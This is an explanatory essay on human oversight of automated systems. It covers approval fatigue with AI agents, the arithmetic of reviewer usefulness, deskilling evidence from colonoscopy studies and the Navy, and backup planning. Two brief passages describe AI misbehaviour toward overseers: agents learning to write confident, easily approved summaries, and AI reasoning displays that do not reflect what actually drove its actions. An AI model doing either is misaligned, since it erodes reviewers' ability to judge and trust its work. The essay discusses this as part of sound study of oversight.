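### When its defenders think oversight can work

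Defenders of human oversight mostly accept the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if the person meets four conditions. She must be able to change the outcome, have access to the relevant facts about the system and the situation, have enough control over her own attention and behaviour, and intend to do the job properly.

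Mitchell and colleagues apply this approach to job design. They recommend that employers reward careful review, drop targets that encourage people to approve as much as possible, and keep the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from the approval. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan fails the last condition, even if she is highly skilled.

Defenders who make this reply concede much to Green. A policy that merely requires a human reviewer does not meet the four conditions, and many existing arrangements probably fail at least one. The two sides still disagree about whether organisations can meet the conditions at a reasonable cost and who should have to prove it. Defenders can take some encouragement from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians did well with an arrangement designed for collaboration. But the researchers used written cases, and a hospital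 under pressure might soon abandon a procedure that takes more than ten minutes per case.

Defenders can also object that most experiments give the person a poor role. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In their 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to the stronger of the two alone, though other differences between the experiments might explain this. A radiologist might add more by checking the patient's history for facts the software never receives than by rereading an image that the software reads better than she does.

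Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a person may be there to treat those affected with dignity or to answer for the result. An organisation that keeps a reviewer for those reasons should say so, because the reviewer's presence is then not evidence that its decisions are more accurate.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents make these conditions harder to meet because they can ask for permission so often. A programming agent may stop for approval before editing a file, again before running a command, and again before installing software, all within a few minutes. The resulting loss of attention is called "approval fatigue".

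Mitchell and colleagues explain why careful approval is demanding. To judge one request properly, the user has to remember the agent's goal, what it has already done, where it is in its plan and what the next step might affect. She is usually also trying to get her own work done, and each refusal delays her. People make routine decisions quickly and out of habit, and find it hard to switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task.

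When harmful requests are rare, users can easily get into the habit of approving everything. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who approves them all makes the right decision 99.5% of the time. She saves effort on every request and may not learn about the harmful one until much later. Experienced developers also take shortcuts that usually work, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes automated tests.

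Reviewers' fatigue may also change how agents behave. If a developer treats user approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the system may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop. It would be serious because reviewers' inattention would lower the quality of the evidence they receive.

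Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users evaluate results, whereas agent users have to authorise an action while the agent's plan is already under way. This difference explains why working with an agent is harder, but it does not prove that people will fail to learn it. Much of the evidence on coding agents still comes from early studies and users' own accounts.

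The most direct remedy is to ask for fewer, more meaningful approvals. An organisation can set limits within which the agent acts freely, let software check anything that needs no judgement, and group related changes into a single review. It can reserve separate, explicit approval for steps with serious consequences. The drawback is that more actions take effect before anyone sees them, so someone has to decide in advance which are safe enough.

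An employer could also watch for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. However, the reviewer may have become more efficient, and collecting the data is a form of workplace surveillance.

### What a reviewer has to add

A simple calculation shows when a reviewer improves accuracy. Suppose the software gives a wrong result in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer's hit rate *h* is the share of those errors that she flags, and her false-alarm rate *f* is the share of sound results that she wrongly flags. If she corrects every error she flags and spoils every sound result she flags, she raises accuracy only if

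*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If software reports on 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, a radiologist who catches half the errors corrects 25 reports. If she also wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct reports, she adds 38 errors, so her review raises the number of wrong reports from 50 to 63.

The more accurate the software, the fewer false alarms a reviewer can raise before she makes decisions worse. Her false-alarm rate is the share of the software's correct answers that she wrongly overrides. If she catches half the software's errors and it is wrong in one case in five, she adds as many errors as she removes at a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. That limit falls to 2.6% when the software is wrong in one case in 20, and to 0.5% when it is wrong in one in 100. This may partly explain why human-AI combinations do badly when the AI alone outperforms the person.

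The limits are looser if some errors do more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents rare but very harmful mistakes may be worth including even if average accuracy falls. Suppose all the software's errors are missed bleeds, and a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. For each missed bleed the radiologist catches, she can then add up to ten false alarms before she does more harm than good.

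If she has no information or skill that the software lacks, she will flag its correct and incorrect results at the same rate. Then *h* equals *f*, and by the formula she improves accuracy only if the software is wrong more than half the time, in which case no hospital would use it. To be useful, she must have information about the patient that the software lacks, or be able to see things in the image that it misses.

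Her job title and years of service are weak evidence that she can do this, because very experienced radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions. Her unaided skill may be worth preserving for other reasons, such as the risk of an outage, but an organisation that relies on her to correct the software's everyday errors should have to show that she does. It could measure her hit rate and false-alarm rate on cases with known answers, including some planted errors, and compare her results with those of the software alone. It would need to repeat the comparison when the software improves, because she may no longer correct more reports than she spoils.

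## Why should people stay able to do the work without the technology?

The case for keeping people able to work unaided is strongest where a system can fail suddenly, the work cannot wait and no other backup is available. People with the skill can also catch the system's errors, explain decisions to those affected, train successors and make it possible to stop using a product. The skills needed, and the number of people who need them, can vary with the purpose.

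### Taking over when the system fails

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* presents the findings of investigators from several US agencies, who interviewed staff afterwards. At the end of the attack, the intruders wiped computers with a program called KillDisk and disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so engineers could not simply switch the power back on from the control room.

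After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, reported for E&E News that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era and that the crews had power back within six hours. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the companies had to move to manual operation and the outage lasted several hours. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* also records that operators had to go to the substations and intervene manually.

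The crews needed controls they could work by hand, and they had to know where to go and which breakers to look for. None of these accounts describes how often the crews had practised, so the case is better evidence for keeping a manual option than for any particular amount of training. Recovery was also incomplete, as all three companies were still running under constraints two months later.

The attack influenced American law. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act became law in December 2019 (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2019). It set up a two-year programme to study, among other things, whether manual procedures could protect the most important parts of the grid (Office of Senator Angus King, *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks*, 2019).

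Some security specialists doubted that a manual fallback was the right lesson. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier in one small region than across several states. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security firm, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of modern defences. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, a utilities association, replied that protection cannot work all the time, so companies also have to plan for recovery. His reply answers Thomas's objection but not Edwards's, because a utility with too few crews cannot restore a large grid by hand, however skilled they are. It has to choose the places where manual operation matters most.

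The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation and later had to rebuild the skill. A sailor measures the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon with a sextant and calculates the ship's position from it. GPS is far more accurate, and the Navy began to phase out sextants and paper charts in 2000. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says the Naval Academy stopped teaching the skill in 2006. AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the Academy cut the full class in the late 1990s. Both dates could be right if shorter lessons continued for some years.

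The Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in the summer of 2015. News reports stressed the fear of cyberattack, but that fear was not new. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* describes a 1997 military exercise that exposed serious weaknesses. Arneson points out that cyberattacks are not the most likely cause of failure, since electrical faults and satellite malfunctions can also leave a ship without GPS.

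At first, the compulsory course included only three hours on celestial navigation, with slides, homework and tests, though nearly 600 midshipmen a year also saw it used on summer cruises. Three hours is enough to explain the method, but not to prepare someone to cross an ocean with it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, the Navy has since lengthened its course for ships' navigators, which includes celestial navigation, from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and now requires ships to practise the skill whenever they cross the open ocean.

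An instructor says that crews brag about sailing 3,000 miles without GPS, and the Navy reports a 17% rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted sailors. Neither shows how accurately a typical crew can find its position from the stars. Measuring that would take an unaided test. Still, the Navy, a large organisation with good reason to trust its technology, changed its mind about a skill it had let lapse and moved from a few hours of theory to regular practice at sea.

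### Catching the system's errors

The Navy also has an everyday use for the old methods. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the navigators' course, argues that people who begin with manual methods understand what the electronic system is doing and can tell when a display "doesn't look right". In NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, the admiral in charge of training compares officers without that understanding to drivers who blindly follow their car's navigation system. NPR also reports that at least one Navy ship had run aground in the previous decade partly because of problems with electronic navigation.

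Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents. A user who approves an agent's next step has to judge that step as an expert would. They note that even experienced programmers rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language they don't know well.

But checking work differs from doing it. A navigator may spot a false GPS position by comparing it with the radar, without using a sextant. In a study before Gan and Gan, Li Gan distinguished producing a first version of some work from judging whether it is correct and fit for use. The study covered 19,265 descriptions of tasks in American jobs.

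This objection applies to some tasks more than others. A radiologist who suspects that the software has missed a bleed has to find it herself, so checking the report and reading the scan are nearly the same skill. An editor, by contrast, can find errors in a translation that would have taken her days to produce. Where checking and producing are different skills, an employer that wants people to catch errors should preserve and test their ability to check without the aid, and can let some of their production skill decline. The need to catch errors also becomes a weaker reason to preserve skill as systems improve and make fewer of them.

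### Giving reasons to those affected

Suppose a benefit office refuses a claim because its software has counted a one-off payment as regular income. An official who could decide the case from the file has a fair chance of spotting that mistake. An official who has only ever passed on the software's decisions can repeat the stated reason, but may not realise that the claimant's explanation disproves it.

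The software could write the explanation, perhaps more clearly and patiently than an overworked official. That would be enough for many people who only want to know which rule applied. But a clear explanation may be untrue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an AI system's displayed reasoning did not reflect what had led to its actions.

People also misdescribe how they reached a decision, so the official's advantage here is not decisive. The better argument is that claimants should be able to challenge the reasons they are given. A claimant needs someone who can follow her reply, see whether it changes the result and act on it. To do this, the official needs to know the rules well, but she does not need to process a hundred claims a day by hand. An office could reasonably ask her to decide a few complete cases from the file and explain her decisions, without requiring her to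 work fast.

### Training successors

As Bainbridge foresaw, an organisation can lose a skill simply because its experienced staff retire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that eventually nobody may understand the work well enough to oversee it. Newer staff may not notice that they lack the skill. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) observes that people usually need a skill to judge whether AI has done a job well, which is why AI's work often impresses them most in fields they know little about.

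Never-skilling is also harder to reverse than deskilling. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a century of memory research showing that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them. Faster relearning would help a radiologist who is out of practice, but not one who never learned to read an unmarked scan.

An alternative to keeping a staff of practitioners is to record what they know. Books, simulators and software tutors can preserve a great deal, as the Navy's experience partly shows. When an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found their position by the stars, one halfheartedly raised her hand and another wavered. But the Academy could restart its celestial navigation lessons because it had a standard textbook, a planetarium and a sailing team that still used the stars in an ocean race.

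Celestial navigation is unusually easy to revive in this way, though, because it follows a written procedure and students can check their answers against GPS. Someone learning to read head scans needs to see very many of them and get feedback from a person who can explain why a faint shadow matters in one image and not in another. Even so, a hospital only needs enough radiologists who teach well, and it has to give trainees real work to do before they see what the software found. The main risk to future skill therefore lies in how employers train beginners, which testing veterans will not fix.

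### Staying free to drop a system or supplier

If a hospital's radiologists can no longer work at a tolerable speed without a piece of software, the hospital has little bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal. The vendor can raise the price or change the product, and the hospital has to accept. The hospital might even discover that the software misses a certain kind of bleed and still be unable to turn it off. If its radiologists can read scans unaided, the hospital can manage without the software, though more slowly.

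People who can do the work without the technology also help the hospital choose a replacement product. To compare two products, the hospital needs cases with trustworthy answers. Later scans and operations provide some of these answers, but experts have to provide the rest, and their judgement should not depend on either product.

A second supplier is often a cheaper safeguard than keeping staff trained in skills they rarely use. If several vendors sell good software, the hospital can switch, and its contract can require notice before a vendor discontinues a product. This protects the hospital against one company's failure or greed. A second supplier helps less if a regulator withdraws every product of that type, or if the competing products depend on the same underlying model and share its faults. Switching may also take months, during which someone still has to read the scans.

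The longer people wait to stop relying on AI, the harder it may be to stop. Margondai and colleagues predict that people who depend on AI will eventually prefer the dependence and no longer see it as a loss. This prediction is theoretical and still needs testing, but a manager who has tried to take a convenient tool away from staff will find it believable.

This is probably the weakest reason for testing each individual, because an organisation can keep its freedom with a small group of capable people and a sensible contract. But it is a good reason for a large buyer, such as a national health service, to know how many capable people it still has.

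### Why employers may keep too little skill

An employer might accept all these arguments and still let the skill decline. Gan and Gan explain why with a model of an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find a particular kind of error. The organisation pays for practice, training and the errors it misses. It knows that skill fades, and it chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

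People and the checker each provide evidence about whether an error is present, and extra evidence helps less when detection is already good. As the checker improves, the same human skill therefore catches fewer additional errors on an ordinary day but costs as much to maintain, so the employer pays for less of it. The loss of skill stays hidden until the checker fails and the organisation has only its skill reserve, meaning the unaided skill it still holds.

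Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checker. Each had worked for a long time without interruption before the checker failed, and each wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
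| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are simulated outcomes, not measured failure rates. They depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and a "period" has no fixed length.

The model's detection formula shows how little incentive an organisation with a good checker has to maintain skill. If the organisation with the best checker maintained as much skill as the one with the worst, it would detect 99.9% of errors instead of 99.3% while the checker worked, a difference a manager would hardly notice. When the checker failed, the organisation would detect 75% instead of 21.5%. With the least informative checker, the same additional skill raises everyday detection from about 53% to 87%, so that employer has a reason to pay for it even if the checker never fails.

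The organisation with the best checker behaves reasonably, because over a long simulated history that includes interruptions it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. It starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and after five periods it detects 62.6% of errors. But during interruptions it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation, and the damage is greatest at the start of an interruption.

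Whether the employer keeps too little skill depends on the standard. It has minimised its expected cost, and a rare interruption adds little to that cost. A regulator might instead set a minimum level of skill, for instance that staff must always be able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker. In the simulation, this minimum adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers. It adds about 15% with the strongest, but the total is still lower than with either of the others. If these proportions held in practice, an employer could afford both the strongest checker and the reserve of skill, but would not keep the reserve unless required to.

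All of this assumes that the employer bears the full harm from the errors it misses, but much of the harm from a missed bleed falls on the patient. When Gan and Gan assumed that the organisation with the intermediate checker bore only 30% of the harm, its detection rate at the start of an interruption fell from 50% to 23%. If it bore less than about 3.4%, it would never invest in skill.

Greater liability would correct only that part of the problem. The organisation with the best checker already bears the full harm but still detects only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails.

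The pattern of outages also matters, and a supplier's average uptime doesn't show it. Gan and Gan compared random outages with outages that come in long runs, keeping the checker out of action 20% of the time in both cases. Compared with random outages, long runs made a first unit of skill worth less while the checker worked and more than twice as much once it had failed. With long runs, the employer therefore has the strongest reason to build skill just after the skill was needed.

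Attackers make the problem worse because they can choose when to strike. The intruders in Ukraine disabled the companies' controls and caused the emergency at the same time. Gan and Gan point out that a policy based on average losses offers little protection against someone who introduces errors when the checker is down.

The result depends on people and the checker being substitutes, so that each is worth less when the other is better. In the model, this holds unless the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and its checker is weak. It may not hold in practice if a good tool makes expertise more useful, for example by pointing an expert to cases that a novice could not interpret. The colonoscopy and aviation evidence that Gan and Gan cite is consistent with skill declining under automation, but it does not show that employers cut practice for the reason in their model. Gan and Gan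 propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order and then testing all the teams without it.

### When it makes sense to let a skill go

People don't miss most of the skills that technology has replaced. Belshaw, for example, no longer does long division because he has a calculator. He uses "unlearning" to mean choosing to let a skill go because it no longer has value to you. Following Harry Braverman, who wrote about the degradation of factory and office work in the 1970s, he asks who makes that choice. A radiologist may choose to stop memorising drug doses, but she hasn't chosen to lose her skill at reading scans if her hospital raises her quota until she has no time to read one unaided.

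It can also be hard to tell whether a skill has lost its value. A pilot may go years without needing to fly by hand in bad weather, and the skill looks useless in the meantime. Lack of recent use is therefore poor evidence that nobody will need a skill. A better guide is to imagine in some detail how the technology could fail and what people would then have to do.

Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and people had similar fears about the printing press and the calculator. Margondai and colleagues give three reasons why AI may be different: it can replace judgement as well as memory and arithmetic, companies often design it to maximise use, and some systems adapt to their users over time. The first seems the most important, because a person who hands over judgement may also lose the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. These are reasons to take the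 problem seriously, but people still have to decide, task by task, which skills are worth the effort of keeping.

A more serious objection is that AI now outperforms people at many tasks. If the software finds 95% of bleeds and the radiologist finds 75%, why pay to maintain her skill? This may well be a good argument against letting her overrule the software. But during an outage the alternative to her reading is no reading at all, and finding 75% of bleeds is then very valuable. As the software improves, a hospital should rely on her less to correct everyday mistakes and treat her skill more as emergency equipment.

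Mitchell and colleagues argue that an AI system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always have some failures, in reply to people who expect well-trained systems to need hardly any oversight. Their claim is plausible, and it follows that an organisation should know what it will do when a failure occurs, though not that a person would catch it.

Practice also takes time away from other work. The Navy dropped celestial navigation partly because officers had to learn a complicated electronic system. The admiral in charge of training told NPR, "we don't have infinite training time available". By 2015 the electronic systems had become easier to use, which freed some time. Other employers could likewise spend a small part of the hours that automation saves on practicing the skill it replaces.

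Keeping people in practice may also harm the public. If a radiologist practises on live cases and the software is better than she is, some patients get a worse reading. A hospital can largely avoid this by using old scans, or by having her record her own opinion before she sees the software's. It still has to pay for her time, and the bill rises with every person and task the requirement covers, so an employer that tried to preserve every skill would probably preserve them all badly.

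### Other ways to prepare for a failure

Human skill is only one form of protection, and an organisation may not need much of it. Gan and Gan mention other protections: a second checker, a pause in the work, a higher tolerance for false alarms and help from outside experts.

A second automated checker can be very effective even if it is worse than the first. If the organisation with the best checker kept in reserve another that was only as good as the worst, it would detect about 53% of errors when the main checker failed, instead of 21.5%, by the model's formula. That would meet the 50% floor without further training.

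The second checker must not fail at the same time as the first or make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one error in 400. If the second misses half of the errors that get past the first, both miss one in 40. Two products may share training data, a reference database or a cloud provider, and a buyer may not know it. Gan and Gan note that a person and a checker can also make the same mistakes if both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

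Pausing the work requires no skill in the task, and it is the best choice when a delay does little harm, such as when a bank makes loan applicants wait a day. But an emergency department cannot delay care for a patient with a suspected haemorrhage, and for the Ukrainian electricity companies, pausing meant leaving customers without power. A delay that is safe at first can also become dangerous if the failure lasts, so the organisation needs to know in advance how long it can wait.

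While the checker is down, people can treat more cases as suspicious and accept more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6% in the organisation with the best checker, and from 50.0% to 78.9% in the one with the intermediate checker. Among 1,000 reports with 50 errors, the first organisation would catch about 15 more errors but wrongly flag about 143 more sound reports. That extra work may be worthwhile for a few hours if a specialist can recheck the flagged reports, but it may achieve nothing if the same tired radiologist has to recheck them all.

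Outside experts are useful if they can arrive before the next important decision. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that electricity companies prepare to call on one another, on contractors and on suppliers after a large attack. This works well when only one company needs help. When a product used by every hospital in a region fails, the hospitals will all call the same few people, who may have been using the product themselves. An agreement with outside experts is therefore of little use unless somebody has checked that the experts still work without the technology and would be free to come.

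Most organisations would do best with a combination. A hospital might queue non-urgent scans, have its most practised radiologists read the urgent ones, and flag doubtful cases more readily until the software works again. It could then concentrate on keeping a few people highly skilled rather than settling for mediocre skill in everyone. But the plan fails if those few are unavailable, so a regulator should ask the hospital to test it in practice and observe the test.

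### Which tasks merit the requirement?

An employer or regulator could use these questions to decide where to require people to stay able to work unaided:

- If the system stopped now, how much harm would follow in the first hour, the first day and the first month? If the answer is very little even after a month, an outage gives no reason to preserve the skill.
- Could the work safely wait, or could a backup that does not share the system's weaknesses take over? If so, a small skill reserve or none may be enough.
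- Could people relearn the skill, or could practised outsiders arrive, before the serious harm began? Relearning may be quick by ordinary standards and still take weeks too long.
- While the system is working, do people with the skill correct more of its errors than they introduce? If not, catching errors is a weak reason to preserve it.
- Could anyone still teach the work, explain a disputed decision or judge a replacement product if the present experts left? A few people may be enough for this, but the organisation should know who they are.
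- Who would suffer if the skill were missing, and did they have any say in letting it go? Where the harm would fall mainly on patients, passengers or claimants, the employer's own judgement of how much skill to keep is likely to be too low.

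## Do people lose skills when a machine does the work?

People often do worse without an automated aid once they have grown used to it, but few studies can show that they have lost a skill. Some may look less carefully because they expect help, and others may never have learned to do the work unaided. People who have lost a skill need practice, those who never learned it need teaching, and those whose attention has slipped may only need to know that no help is coming.

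Randomised experiments show fairly clearly that beginners can learn less when AI does the work for them. The evidence on experienced people is weaker, and much of the recent argument is about a single study of doctors in Poland.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. It is a standard measure of performance, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

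Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software analyses the video during the examination and draws a green box around possible polyps. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

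The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

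The fall was very uneven. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, because unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate among the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The five women account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections, so the overall result depends heavily on them.

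It is also unclear whether patients came to harm. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate in both periods, and they found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after. There were too few cases to rule out a moderate change. Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, pointed out in Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025) that nobody knows how many polyps the patients had.

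### Different patients, busier clinics or less effort

The patients differed between the two periods. More were men after AI was introduced (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they grouped age only as under 60 or not, so a patient of 30 counted the same as one of 59. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the adjustment probably did not remove the effects of all these differences. She adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

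Workload is another possible cause. The centres performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies before they introduced the AI and 1,382 in a similar period afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors on a tighter schedule may have been rushed or tired.

However, the increase happened because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres gave the vacant appointments to people on their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced one kind of examination with another rather than doing nearly twice as many. Workload is then a less convincing explanation, but the change in patients is more worrying because it came within weeks of the AI's introduction. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time,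 the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, which would have shown whether doctors were hurrying.

Detection was also lower than expected with the AI switched on. In the later period, doctors using the AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. If the AI helped in Poland and nothing else had changed, the assisted rate should have been above 28.4%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become less watchful whether or not the AI was on.

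Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors got worse at working without AI. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials may have got worse in the same way. That is possible, but it depends on how each trial was run and whether the doctors in the unaided group had also been using AI.

Even if the doctors did get worse, they had probably not lost a skill. Hulleman and Osmani both pointed out that three months is a short time to forget something the doctors had done for decades. The doctors also kept practising, since they did 47% of their examinations in the later period without AI.

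Reduced effort fits the timing better than lost skill. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Michigan Public that doctors may be subconsciously waiting for the green box and paying less attention. An eye-tracking experiment that his team cites found that doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used AI. Hulleman's research on mammograms found that non-experts searched less well if they knew they could get AI help by pushing a button, which he calls a "safety-net effect". Skill cannot disappear that quickly, so attention or effort must explain Hulleman's result.

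But the Polish doctors knew when the AI was off, because they saw no boxes. Reduced effort could explain the fall only if a habit of waiting for the box persisted on days when no box could appear. That is plausible for a habit, but nobody measured the doctors' eye movements on those days.

### The published letters

Several doctors and researchers responded in the journal. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors in the study may have redirected their skill. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can give less attention to scanning each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues see no harm in this unless the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without the AI. The study has no data on those other tasks, so it can neither support nor refute the idea.

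Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They pointed out that the main result did not count serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer but look different from ordinary adenomas. They also feared that trainees who search for the software's markings may never learn to search the way a good doctor does.

In their reply, the Polish team agreed that the effect could be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They called their study hypothesis-generating and said the field now needs trials to determine whether the effect is genuine. This position is more cautious and easier to defend than Budzyń and Romańczyk's earlier statement to GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

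### Japan and Norway: no loss found

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors. They then used a running tally of each group's results to see whether performance rose or fell over time.

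Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI was introduced kept improving when they worked without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, and doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill. The researchers also left out examinations by novices. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong for a study at one centre by a team that included the software's developers. The editorial also describes the fall in Poland as greatest among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

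Henry and East raised a different concern in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The Japanese doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI but only 0.7% of those examined with it. Henry and East suggested that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the cancers were few and averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way nobody had measured. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it weakens the study, which relies on the two groups being alike.

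A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 came closer to testing what happens when AI is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. This measure needs no laboratory test but relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

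Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as at the start. The six experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and was 27.2% after its removal, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

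| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Four centres in Poland | One centre in Japan | Three clinics in Norway |
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 53, no novices | 13, seven of them inexperienced |
| Length | About six months | Three years | About three and a half years |
| Unaided work measured | Before AI, then on days between AI use | While doctors also worked with AI | Before AI, then after its removal |
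| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Held steady or improved | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI encourages a habit of waiting for help, the habit may fade soon after the help ends. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the explanation is not simply one team defending its result against another's.

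The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of detection ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland. The trial also averaged results over more than 100 examinations per doctor after the AI was gone. That average might hide a drop in the first 20 examinations if the doctor then recovered, but those first patients are the ones at risk when software suddenly fails.

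The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have depended little on the AI, since it had not improved their results. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors about similar software. Most late-career doctors found its alerts distracting and chose to stop using it, while early-career doctors often responded to every alert. If experienced doctors in Norway felt the same way, their stable results are weak evidence about people who come to rely on an aid.

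The inexperienced Norwegians are therefore the more informative group, because they benefited from the AI and did not get measurably worse when they lost it. But on average about 17 months passed between their first and last periods. They might have been expected to improve in that time, so an unchanged rate could hide some loss of skill or some learning that failed to happen. Another study found that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 examinations, and if that applies here, there was less improvement to expect. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period, so their individual results are very uncertain.

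### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

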